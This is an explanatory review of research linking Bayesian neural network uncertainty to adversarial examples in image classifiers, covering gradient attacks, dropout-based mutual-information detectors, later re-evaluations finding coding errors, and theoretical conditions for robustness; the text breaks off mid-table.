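# Adversarial examples and Bayesian neural network uncertainty: research from Yarin Gal's OATML group and the work that built on it

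## Bayesian neural networks, two kinds of uncertainty, and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine learning model gives a wrong answer, often with high confidence. A typical example is a photograph whose pixels have changed too little for a person to notice, but enough that an image classifier mislabels it. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers it learns in training, instead of a single value for each. It predicts by averaging the outputs of many networks drawn from that distribution, and the spread of those outputs indicates how much to trust the average.

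Three papers published between 2018 and 2020 connected Bayesian neural network uncertainty with adversarial examples. Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal of the University of Oxford wrote the first two. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) proposed that disagreement among the sampled networks can reveal that an image has been attacked. A few months later, in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) proved that a model meeting certain ideal conditions has no adversarial examples. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) then argued in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that averaging over networks cancels the gradients that common attacks follow. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found coding errors in the published tests from this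 line of work and successfully attacked the models they retested.

### How an attack works

Smith and Gal concede that "adversarial" has no precise definition. Most researchers mean an input that is close to a real one by some distance measure but that the model misclassifies with a high score. Gal and Smith also include "garbage" images, which don't look like anything but still get a confident label.

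The distance limit is written ε (epsilon). In the attacks that matter here, it is the most that any single pixel may change. Image files commonly store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often rescale this to run from 0 to 1, so the same limit can be written as 8 or as 8/255 (about 0.031). On the 0-to-1 scale, Feng and colleagues list the usual values as 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

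A limit of 0.3 lets an attacker change each pixel by up to 76 of the 255 grey levels, which anyone would see. The justification is that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, so a person can still read the digit. That justification fails if the limit exceeds 0.5, because the attacker can then turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Training a network means computing how its loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, responds to each weight, and then nudging the weights to reduce it. FGSM holds the weights still and computes how the loss responds to each pixel:

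x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(w, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, w the weights and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓ L has one entry per pixel. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry, so every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. These small changes can have a large effect because they add up across many pixels. In a linear unit with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the attack shifts the output by ε·m·n, which grows with n even though no pixel moves by more than ε. With ε at 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues got one MNIST network to misclassify 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

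Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the same move in small steps:

x_next = Π(x_now + α · sign(∇ₓ L(w, x_now, y)))

The step size α is much smaller than ε, and the projection Π brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit. PGD computes a fresh gradient at every step, so it can follow a curved loss surface, whereas FGSM uses only the gradient at the starting point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started from a random point inside the permitted region and took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, with ε at 0.3. On CIFAR-10 they used an ε of 8 and steps of 2, both on the 0-to-255 scale.

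Their results provide a benchmark for other defences. An ordinarily trained MNIST network classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly, but only 6.4% under FGSM. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network on PGD-attacked images from the start, its robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs it still classified correctly, stayed above 89% against every attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, the same method gave 56.1% under FGSM but only 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, so testing only with FGSM can overstate a model's robustness. This method, called adversarial training, is slow and somewhat reduces accuracy on clean images. BNNs appealed to researchers partly because they hoped to get protection without it.

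### From one network to a distribution over networks

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights. Many other settings would fit the training data about as well, and the Bayesian approach keeps all of them, each in proportion to its plausibility. It starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over the weights before any data, and multiplies it by the likelihood p(D | w), the probability of the training data D under those weights. The result, after rescaling so that it sums to one, is the posterior:

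p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

To classify a new image x, one draws T sets of weights from the posterior, runs the image through each of the T networks and averages the class probabilities:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/T) · Σ p(y | x, wᵢ)

Drawing the samples is difficult because a modern network has millions of weights, and nobody can compute its posterior exactly. The papers on BNNs and adversarial examples rely on three approximations, and much of the disagreement over their experiments depends on which approximation the experimenters used.

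Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) gives the closest approximation to the true posterior. It simulates a particle sliding over a landscape shaped by the posterior and periodically records the particle's position as a sample. If run for long enough, it yields samples from the true posterior, but this takes a lot of computation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, reported that one sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and they spread the work over 512 of Google's TPU chips. Feng and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights. But Carbone and colleagues ran HMC on an MNIST network with about 1.8 million, so the limit presumably depends on the available compute and on how closely the samples have to match the true posterior.

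Variational inference (VI) replaces sampling with optimisation. It chooses a simple family of distributions, such as an independent bell curve for each weight, and fits it as closely as possible to the posterior. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), by Charles Blundell and colleagues, introduced the standard version, Bayes by Backprop. Each weight needs a centre and a width, which doubles the number of parameters, but VI still takes far less computation than HMC. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports that VI uses about two orders of magnitude fewer operations in small test networks.

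Monte Carlo dropout takes even less computation. Dropout was originally a way to reduce overfitting by switching off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani, then both at Cambridge, showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015, presented at ICML 2016) that training this way already amounts to a form of VI. One can therefore leave dropout on when predicting, run the same image through the network T times, and treat the varied outputs as samples from an approximate posterior. The model needs no new parameters or retraining, but each prediction takes T passes instead of one.

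Both shortcuts tend to make the model overconfident. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (Li and Gal, 2017) explains that the usual VI objective penalises the simple distribution for covering weights that the true posterior rules out, but not for missing weights that the posterior allows. The fitted distribution therefore often settles on one cluster of similar networks, which disagree less than they should. This seriously weakens methods that detect attacks by looking for disagreement.

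Samplers have become faster since these papers came out. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, report that newer samplers take about as long as the optimisation run that precedes them, where older ones took 10 or 100 times as long, and that the newer ones work on networks with tens of millions of weights. Between 2018 and 2020, a researcher who wanted a realistic image classifier had little choice but to use dropout or another form of variational inference.

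### Telling ambiguity from ignorance

A model can be unsure about an image for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. For example, a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 stays ambiguous however many digits the model has seen. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data. When the training set doesn't determine what the network should output for an image, different networks that fit the training data give different outputs.

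Entropy measures the total. For class probabilities p it is

H(p) = −Σ p · log p

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Applied to the averaged prediction, it is the predictive entropy, which runs from 0 (certainty) to log 2, or 0.693 nats, when there are two classes. It rises with either kind of uncertainty. To isolate the epistemic part, Smith and Gal subtract the average entropy of the individual sampled networks, which leaves the mutual information (MI) between the label and the weights:

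MI = H(average prediction) − average of H(each network's prediction)

Equivalently, MI is how much we would expect to learn about the weights from the image's true label. If the plausible networks all give the same output, the label cannot help us choose between them, so MI is zero.

An example with two sampled networks and two classes is enough to show how it behaves. The table gives the probability each network assigns to "cat" when the other class is "dog".

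| Image | Network A | Network B | Average | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of the networks | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Networks disagree | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |
| Confident | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The ambiguous image and the disputed one have the same averaged prediction, and so the same predictive entropy. Only MI separates them. This is a reason to use MI in a detector, since a detector based on predictive entropy would also flag blurry photographs that aren't adversarial.

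An attacker wants the outcome in the confident row. Smith and Gal point out that MI can never exceed predictive entropy, so an attack that pushes the averaged prediction towards certainty in the wrong class also pushes MI down. A detector based on MI can therefore work only if attacks fail to make all the sampled networks give the same wrong answer.

### The off-manifold hypothesis

There is a geometric reason to expect such failures. Almost none of the possible arrangements of pixels look like a photograph. The images that a camera pointed at cats and dogs could produce form a thin, curved set inside the space of all images, like a sheet of paper in a room. Researchers call this set the data manifold. Training constrains a network on or near the manifold and hardly at all elsewhere. Smith and Gal adopt the hypothesis that adversarial images lie off the manifold, in regions where the network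 extrapolates without constraint.

If so, one could in principle detect them by measuring how far an input lies from the manifold. This distance is hard to measure directly, because pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor guide to visual similarity and models of image density scale badly. Epistemic uncertainty can be used instead. Gal and Smith illustrate this with functions drawn from a BNN on a toy dataset. The functions all pass through the training points but take different, rather arbitrary values away from them, so disagreement among the functions roughly indicates distance from the data.

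The argument depends on two claims, and either could be false on its own. The first is that attacks move images off the data manifold. Gal and Smith themselves cite a counterexample from Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who found adversarial examples exactly on the manifold in an artificial dataset of two concentric spheres. The second is that the sampled networks disagree about images off the manifold. This may hold for the true posterior but not for dropout, which tends to underestimate uncertainty.

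Early results suggested that uncertainty could help detect adversarial examples. Li and Gal found that the uncertainty of their dropout networks rose on adversarial MNIST digits, and took this as a sign that the digits lay outside the training distribution. Reuben Feinman and colleagues reported successful detection with dropout in the same year. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then attacked a range of published defences, and accounts differ on how well Feinman's method held up. Smith and Gal describe it as a partial exception to the general failure of these defences, while Feng and colleagues list it as broken. The view that it partly held up was one of the motivations for the 2018 work.

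### Who wrote the papers

Gal leads OATML, the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group, and supervised Smith's doctorate there from 2017 to 2022. OATML's *Lewis Smith* page lists both 2018 papers. The one on detection appeared at UAI, the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, while the one on idealised models is listed only as a preprint.

The 2020 NeurIPS paper is not OATML work. Ginevra Carbone and Luca Bortolussi were at the University of Trieste, and Guido Sanguinetti was at Edinburgh and at SISSA, a research school in Trieste. The other three authors, Luca Laurenti, Andrea Patane and Matthew Wicker, were in Gal's department at Oxford, but none of the six appears in OATML's *Group Members*. Carbone and colleagues cite the 2018 paper on idealised models and work with a similar picture of a thin data manifold, but they wanted attacks to fail, whereas Smith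 and Gal wanted to flag attacked images. They also object that nobody could check Gal and Smith's conditions in practice, because that would mean verifying that a network respects every symmetry of the data.

The same six authors returned to the subject in Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, which calls the 2020 paper a preliminary version. Their critics have a closer tie to OATML. Tim Rudner, joint first author of the 2024 re-evaluation, was a doctoral student in Gal's group from 2017 to 2024 and overlapped with Smith for five years.

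## Detecting adversarial images by mutual information

Before Smith and Gal, other researchers had tried to detect attacks using dropout uncertainty, mostly on MNIST digits. Li and Gal measured that uncertainty with entropy, and Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used the variance of the sampled predictions. Smith and Gal argued that mutual information (MI) is the better measure, tried to explain why variance had worked anyway, and tested MI on photographs of cats and dogs.

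### Blended digits

Smith and Gal blended pairs of MNIST digits in two ways to show that entropy raises false alarms on merely ambiguous images. The first averaged two digits pixel by pixel, which superimposes them into an image unlike anything a person would write. The second used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Averaging two digits' codes and decoding the result gives a plausible digit somewhere between the two.

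Entropy was high midway along both paths. MI stayed roughly flat along the path through the codes but had a clear peak along the pixel path. Smith and Gal repeated the comparison at 3,000 random midpoints between different digits, and again MI separated the two kinds of blend while entropy did not. This fits the theory if, as they assumed, the autoencoder's outputs lie close to the data manifold. But they had not optimised these images to fool the network, as an attacker would by searching for unfamiliar images on which the network is confident.

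### Attacks lower uncertainty by accident

MI cannot exceed predictive entropy, so any attack that makes the network more confident lowers the maximum possible MI. An attack can do this even if the attacker doesn't know that a detector exists, because most attacks try to make the wrong class more probable.

Feinman and colleagues had already found that this effect can be large. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with the basic iterative method (BIM), essentially PGD without the random starting point, and measured the variance over 50 dropout passes. When they stopped each attack as soon as the label changed, the variance rose in 83.4% of images. When they let the attack run well past that point, the variance rose in only 4.0%, so nearly every attacked image looked more certain than the original.

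Their detector could handle this because it also used an estimate of how densely training images surround the new image in the network's last hidden layer. That density fell for 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 images from the longer attack. The combined detector achieved an AUC of 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on MNIST. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random attacked image above a random normal one, so guessing would give 0.5. These figures give little indication of how well uncertainty alone would have done.

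### Is variance a stand-in for mutual information?

Smith and Gal explained the success of variance by arguing that it approximates MI. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that sampled network i gives to class j, and p̄ⱼ the average over the T networks. Then

MI = Σⱼ [ (1/T) Σᵢ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ − p̄ⱼ log p̄ⱼ ]

They replace log p with p − 1, the first term of its Taylor series around p = 1. The linear parts cancel, which leaves

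MI ≈ Σⱼ [ (1/T) Σᵢ pᵢⱼ² − p̄ⱼ² ] = Σⱼ Vⱼ

where Vⱼ is the variance of class j's probability across the networks. The variance score is this sum divided by the number of classes, so on this argument the two measures differ only by a constant factor.

The weak point is the choice of p = 1. The approximation is good only for probabilities close to 1, and at most one class can have such a probability. Expanding around the average p̄ⱼ instead gives

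MI ≈ ½ Σⱼ Vⱼ / p̄ⱼ

Now the factor depends on the prediction. The table compares the two approximations with the exact value for two sampled networks and two classes.

| Probability of "cat" in the two networks | Sum of variances | Expansion around the average | Exact MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 0.05 and 0.15 | 0.0050 | 0.0139 | 0.0145 |
| 0.07 and 0.13 | 0.0018 | 0.0050 | 0.0051 |

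Smith and Gal's leading term is accurate when the average prediction is near 0.5. For predictions of 0.05 and 0.15, it gives about a third of the true MI, and at an average of 0.01 it would be too small by a factor of about 25. Variance is a reasonable rough substitute for MI because both fall to zero when the networks agree. But the two can rank images differently, and they differ most on confident predictions, which are what attacks produce. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the approximation for ensembles of networks.

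### An attacker who knows about the detector

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors, including Feinman's dropout detector. The attack looks for the smallest change to an image, measured by Euclidean distance between pixel values, that produces a chosen wrong label. When the attack was not designed to evade the detector, dropout variance caught 75% of the attacked images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

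They then attacked the detector as well. Their first attempt treated "detected" as an extra class for the attack to avoid, and the detector still caught 60%. Next they drew a set of dropout networks, held each one fixed, and searched for a single image that all of them would mislabel in the same way. This succeeded 98% of the time but needed larger changes. The average distance on MNIST rose from 2.05 to 3.68, enough that a person might begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 it grew about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes were still invisible.

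Carlini and Wagner called this the only defence of the ten that was "not completely broken". Their attack nearly always worked, but it had to change the image much more, so later papers disagree about whether the attack broke the defence. Switching from variance to MI would not remove the weakness, because MI is also almost zero when the sampled networks all give the same confident answer.

### The cats-and-dogs test

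Smith and Gal wanted a harder test than MNIST, where defences often look better than they are. They took a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier already trained on a large photo collection, and replaced its final layer with dropout and a new layer that they trained to tell cats from dogs. They averaged 20 passes for each prediction. Because they applied dropout only to the part they retrained, the sampled networks shared their earlier layers and differed only in which final features reached the classifier. These samples cover very little of the variation a full posterior would contain.

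They attacked the model with BIM, a one-step fast gradient method (FGM, here the same as FGSM), and the momentum iterative method (MIM), which carries over part of its direction from one step to the next. The normal images were a mix of clean photographs and photographs with added random noise. The table gives the results for the dropout model, with ε on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Attack | ε | AUC of entropy | AUC of MI | AUC of MI, successful attacks only | Labels changed |
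|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 5 | 0.071 | 0.728 | 0.733 | 90% |
| MIM | 5 | 0.048 | 0.657 | 0.669 | 92% |
| FGM | 5 | 0.426 | 0.557 | 0.497 | 56% |
| BIM | 10 | 0.069 | 0.708 | 0.723 | 92% |
| MIM | 10 | 0.053 | 0.661 | 0.665 | 91% |
| FGM | 10 | 0.480 | 0.529 | 0.491 | 55% |

Smith and Gal concluded that only MI was useful. Even so, 0.728 is modest, and MI could not detect successful FGM attacks at all.

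The AUC of 0.07 for entropy means that the prediction was more confident for the attacked image than for the normal one in about 93% of random pairs. A detector that instead flagged low entropy would have had an AUC of 0.93, easily beating MI, though an attacker could probably evade it by stopping earlier, at a less confident prediction. Smith and Gal suggested that the pattern arose because the dataset contains many ambiguous photographs.

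They wrote that they did not claim dropout alone "provides a very convincing defence". They blamed the quality of the approximation, since dropout leaves gaps where the model is confident about nonsense images. They also wrote that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones, but their attack success rates suggest the opposite. BIM at ε = 5 changed 90% of labels with dropout on and 76% with the same weights and dropout off.

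Later papers described the experiments less cautiously. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training* (2022) says they clearly demonstrated that MI "vastly outperformed" entropy.

### Three coding errors

Feng and colleagues examined the published code and found three mistakes.

One problem involved batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. In training it uses the average and spread of the current batch of images, but at test time it should use fixed values. Smith and Gal's code left it in training mode and processed clean, noisy and attacked images separately. The network's output for an image therefore depended partly on its group, and the detector could have used that difference.

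The code also wrongly clipped the noisy images to between 0 and 1, although their pixel values were on a 0-to-255 scale. This erased nearly everything in the photographs, leaving images that looked much alike and had very little epistemic uncertainty. The detector accepted them and rejected both clean and attacked images, which inflated the AUC.

If half the normal images were noisy and every noisy image scored below every attacked image, the noisy images would contribute 0.5 to the AUC. The clean images would then need to contribute only 0.228 to reach the reported 0.728, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.456 on clean images alone, slightly worse than guessing. Smith and Gal don't give the actual proportions, but an error of this kind could account for all of MI's apparent success.

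The remaining mistake is the "double softmax", which Feng and colleagues found in all the earlier work they re-examined. Softmax is the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. Standard attack software expects raw scores and applies softmax itself, but a BNN has to average probabilities, so its output has already gone through softmax. A second softmax turns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.73 and 0.27. With two classes, the loss then stays between about 0.31 and 1.31 instead of growing without limit as the correct class becomes less probable. This shrinks the gradients and weakens the attack.

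This error probably mattered less for cats and dogs than the other two. With two classes, both versions of the loss fall whenever the probability of the correct class rises, so their gradients have the same sign at every pixel. An attack that uses only the signs takes the same step with either version, unless the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. With ten classes, the extra softmax can also change the gradient's direction.

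### Detection after the corrections

Feng and colleagues measured selective accuracy instead of recomputing the AUCs, so they give no corrected figure to compare with 0.728. Selective accuracy is the model's accuracy after excluding the images it is least certain about. If uncertainty picks out attacked images, accuracy should rise as more images are excluded. On the corrected cats-and-dogs test at ε = 10, accuracy stayed flat or fell, so detection was no better than chance, and MI had no advantage over total uncertainty. A stronger attack first made the network misclassify images with dropout off, then reduced its uncertainty with dropout on. This attack cut accuracy to 2% and also evaded the detector.

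They also ran new tests on other datasets, with half the images clean and half attacked. They summarised each curve by its average height as the share of refused images goes from 0 to 99%. Suppose the model classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked image wrongly. A perfect detector starts at 50% accuracy and reaches 100% once it has refused half the images, for an average of 87.5. The worst detector refuses all the clean images first and averages 12.5, while random refusal averages 50.

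The table shows results for small networks on MNIST at ε = 0.3. PGD+ takes 40 steps to change the label and another 40 to reduce uncertainty. Function-space variational inference, a newer form of VI, works with the functions a network computes instead of its individual weights.

| Method | Noisy | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.95 | 86.67 | 63.16 | 60.16 |
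| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.97 | 83.33 | 24.58 | 27.33 |
| Variational inference on weights | 99.98 | 74.98 | 35.28 | 20.28 |
| Function-space variational inference | 98.84 | 88.53 | 38.79 | 17.52 |

The scores in the noisy column aren't comparable with the others. They are close to 100 because the networks still classify noisy digits correctly, so they don't show that the networks detect noise. FGSM scores are high partly because FGSM leaves some images correctly classified, but uncertainty also helped to catch the rest. Under plain PGD, which targets only the label, the dropout score fell to 24.58, so the network was mostly more certain about attacked digits than about clean ones. The three methods that Feng and colleagues could run on CIFAR-10 scored between 19 and 23 under PGD and PGD+.

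HMC was an exception on MNIST, where its score stayed above 50 even when the attack targeted uncertainty, although Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing. On Fashion-MNIST it scored 47.73 under PGD and 41.30 under PGD+, well ahead of the other methods. These results give some support to Smith and Gal's suspicion that dropout's poor approximation was part of the problem. But the HMC network had only about 100,000 weights, and a score of 60 is far too low for a usable detector.

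These new tests used only total uncertainty, because MI had shown no advantage on cats and dogs, so they don't directly test an MI detector with HMC. MI can't exceed total uncertainty, so lowering total uncertainty limits how high MI can be. But MI could still separate adversarial images from clean ones if it were even lower on the clean images.

Uncertainty is more useful when nobody is trying to manipulate it. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) found MI to be the more informative score for recognising CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar to a model trained on CIFAR-100. Feng and colleagues tested how easily an attacker could defeat this kind of detection. They gave MNIST networks a mixture of digit and clothing images and altered only the clothing images to reduce uncertainty. The dropout score fell from 83.88 to 20.01, as the network rejected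 the digits and accepted the clothing.

### Why detection is not an easier problem

Researchers turned to detection partly because it looked easier than classifying attacked images correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference is smaller than it seems. Suppose a detector is robust at distance ε, meaning that it labels a clean image correctly and, for any altered version within ε, either rejects it or still gives the right label. From this one can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2:

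1. Run the detector on the image. If it accepts the image, use its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 for an image that it accepts, and use that label.

The search always succeeds because the original clean image lies within ε/2 of the altered one. Any image it finds is at most ε from the original, and the detector correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance, so the classifier gives the right answer.

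The search would take far too long to run, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that lack of data limits current robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. A strong claim about detection should therefore surprise us as much as the equivalent claim about classification. The reported results for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier much more robust than the best then known. Feinman's, for example, implied at least 43% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance where the best classifier reached 36%.

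The 14 detectors Tramèr examined did not include Smith and Gal's, and an AUC of 0.728 is too low to imply a breakthrough in robust classification. The theorem is more relevant to the hope that a better posterior would make MI a reliable detector. Such a detector would nearly solve robust classification, so a claim to have one would need much stronger evidence than success against a few fixed attacks.

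In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) compare a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones instead of judging each image separately. They measure how widely the images' features spread inside the network and how those features respond to random noise. They call both measures uncertainty, but they use a single network with no distribution over its weights. On batches of ten images, with perturbations limited to 4/255, the test almost always detected the attack, and they report that it also withstood an attack designed against it. Harmless changes in the incoming images can also trigger the test, and it can't identify which images in a batch are adversarial.

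## Conditions under which an ideal model has no adversarial examples

Gal and Smith proved that a model has no adversarial examples, on or off the data manifold, if it meets two conditions. Together, these guarantee that no image can make all the sampled networks agree on a wrong answer. The invariance condition requires the model's output to stay the same under any change that preserves an image's correct label, such as a small shift. The uncertainty condition requires epistemic uncertainty to be high everywhere except close to the training points.

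### The theorem

The proof deals with two classes, and p is the predicted probability of class 1. A prediction is confident if p is above 1 − τ or below τ, for some small threshold τ such as 0.1. (Gal and Smith call the threshold ε, which is also the usual symbol for the size of a perturbation.) They define an adversarial example as either

- an input far from the training data that the model classifies confidently, such as a garbage image, or
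- a slightly altered version of a confidently classified input that the model confidently puts in a different class.

An alteration that only makes the model uncertain doesn't count as an adversarial example, so an attacker might still be able to make an ideal model output "don't know" for every image.

Gal and Smith assume that the output varies continuously with the input, that no training image carries both labels, and that every sampled network fits the training set perfectly, assigning each image a probability of exactly 1 or 0. They also define a larger, theoretical training set that includes every version of each image that the data's invariances allow. This set may be infinite, and no network is trained on it. A network with the right invariances that fits the original images also fits the added ones.

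The proof then has four steps:

1. Around each point of the enlarged training set there is a ball within which the model stays confident in that point's label. The output at the centre is exactly 0 or 1, and a continuous function needs some distance to move by τ.
2. Outside all the balls, MI is higher than H(τ), the entropy of a prediction with probability τ. This is the uncertainty condition itself, which the proof takes as given. For τ = 0.1, H(τ) is 0.325 nats.
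3. Entropy is never lower than MI, so it also exceeds H(τ) outside the balls. With two classes, p must then lie between τ and 1 − τ, so the prediction isn't confident.
4. Every input is either outside the balls, where the model is unsure, or inside one, where the model gives the label of the training point at its centre. Neither can be adversarial.

The last step assumes that the centre's label is correct throughout the ball. This is justified only if the enlarged training set is rich enough that any ball extending into the other class would contain a training point from that class. The theorem also does not specify how large the balls are.

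### What each condition does on two spheres

Gal and Smith had to answer a counterexample built from two concentric spheres. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and treated each sphere as a class. They trained an ordinary network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD from points on the spheres, moving each point back onto its sphere after every step, and still found misclassified points. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a point to the nearest error was only 0.18.

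Gal and Smith answer that the network lacks the data's symmetry. The label depends only on distance from the centre, so a network that ignores direction needs only one training point from each sphere to classify every point on both correctly. They worked out by argument how several idealised models would behave.

| Idealised model | Errors on the spheres | Confident far from the data | Accepts new valid points |
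|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Possible | Possible | Yes |
| Ordinary network that ignores direction | None | Possible | Yes |
| BNN | None | No | Hardly any |
| BNN that ignores direction | None | No | All |
| Nearest neighbour with a distance cut-off | None | No | Hardly any |

An ordinary network that ignores direction classifies points correctly at distances 1 and 1.3, but nothing constrains its output at distance 5, so it may confidently predict either class there. Networks sampled from an ideal BNN disagree at that distance.

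The BNN without the symmetry is safe only because it rejects almost every input. When Gilmer and colleagues sampled 10,000 random points on the inner sphere, the closest pair were 1.25 apart. The outer sphere is only 0.3 away, so a ball around an inner training point must have a radius below 0.3 to exclude points of the other class. A new inner point will almost never fall inside such a ball. The uncertainty condition therefore prevents adversarial examples, but the model also needs the invariance condition to be useful.

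### Can any model meet the conditions?

Gal and Smith say they have not proved that an ideal BNN exists, and they treat whether real BNNs come close to the ideal as an empirical question. But their definitions imply that no continuous model trained on both classes can meet the uncertainty condition as written.

The region that the balls cover must have an edge, because the output can't get from near 1 to near 0 without passing through the values between. A point on this edge is outside the region, because a ball doesn't include its own surface, so its MI must be higher than H(τ). But there are points inside the balls arbitrarily close to it, where p is above 1 − τ or below τ. By continuity, p at the edge point is at least 1 − τ or at most τ, so the entropy there is at most H(τ), and MI can't exceed entropy. With τ at 0.1, MI would have to be more than 0.325 nats at a point where it can be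 at most 0.325.

Changing "higher than" to "at least" would admit only very strange models, because MI at the edge would have to equal the entropy. That happens only if every sampled network is completely certain and a fraction τ of them predict the opposite class.

A weaker condition is enough for the proof. Step 3 uses MI only to show that p lies between τ and 1 − τ outside the balls, so one could require that directly. This version is consistent with continuity, and it is easy to construct functions that satisfy it, such as one that outputs 1 or 0 at each training point and fades to 0.5 a short distance away. But it assumes that the model is never confident away from its training data, which is most of what the theorem was supposed to establish.

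The invariance condition is just as hard to meet, because it covers every transformation that preserves the correct labels of the training images, including one that swaps a cat photograph for any other cat photograph. A network with all these invariances would already classify every valid photograph correctly.

Carbone and colleagues considered this condition uncheckable. Gal and Smith concede that the invariances of real data are hard to define, and suggest relying on test accuracy. They show that a model with zero expected error respects every invariance, except perhaps on a set of inputs with zero probability. Test accuracy is a reasonable measure of how many valid images a model accepts, but it doesn't guarantee that the model respects the invariances. Gilmer and colleagues' network passed 20 million tests and still had errors close to typical points.

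### Bayesian inference on the spheres

Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, tried Bayesian methods on a smaller version of the problem, with 1,000 training points in 500 dimensions. They used logistic regression on the squared coordinates, which gives an ellipsoidal decision boundary. This model is simple enough for accurate sampling from the posterior, though it isn't a neural network. Their attack searched the spheres for the point with the highest predicted probability of the wrong class.

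| Method | Average probability of the correct class, new points | Highest probability of the wrong class | Same attacked point, newly drawn models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best fit | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| Posterior sampling, symmetric prior | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

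Posterior sampling made the model unsure about an error it had previously made with confidence, and slightly reduced its confidence on new points. The symmetric prior favours similar weights for all the coordinates, as a spherical boundary requires. It restored full confidence on new points and brought the worst case below 0.5, so the attack found no errors. Gal and Smith's argument predicts this pattern. The bootstrap, which refits the model to random resamples of the data, barely helped.

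The result for posterior sampling without the symmetric prior fits the theory less well. An ideal BNN without the symmetry should reject nearly every new point, yet this model gave them an average probability of 0.976. It generalised by being confident far from its training points, which violates the uncertainty condition. The attack also stayed on the spheres, so the test did not cover garbage inputs.

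### Digits with a known density

Nobody knows the probability density of natural images, so Gal and Smith generated images whose density they could compute. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and can generate new ones, to turn each MNIST digit into a code of two numbers. They kept the codes for the 0s, 1s and 4s, placed a small Gaussian bump on each, drew 5,000 new codes from the resulting density and decoded them into images. This dataset, Manifold MNIST, breaks one of the theorem's assumptions because some of its images are ambiguous between two digits.

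As the one-step FGM attack made images adversarial to an ordinary network, their density fell. This was almost bound to happen, because the decoder's images form a two-dimensional surface in a space with one dimension per pixel, and nearly any change to the pixels moves an image off that surface.

They then sampled a BNN with HMC and computed its MI over a grid of codes. MI tended to be high where density was low, as the theory requires. But every image in the grid came from the decoder and so lay on the surface. The correlation shows that uncertainty rises along the surface away from the data, but it doesn't show whether uncertainty rises in the directions that attacks take.

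The most direct test was an attack on the HMC network using MIM, the momentum-based method. The table gives the share of images whose label changed under the attack and, for comparison, under random noise of the same size.

| Network | ε | MIM attack | Random noise | Average entropy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
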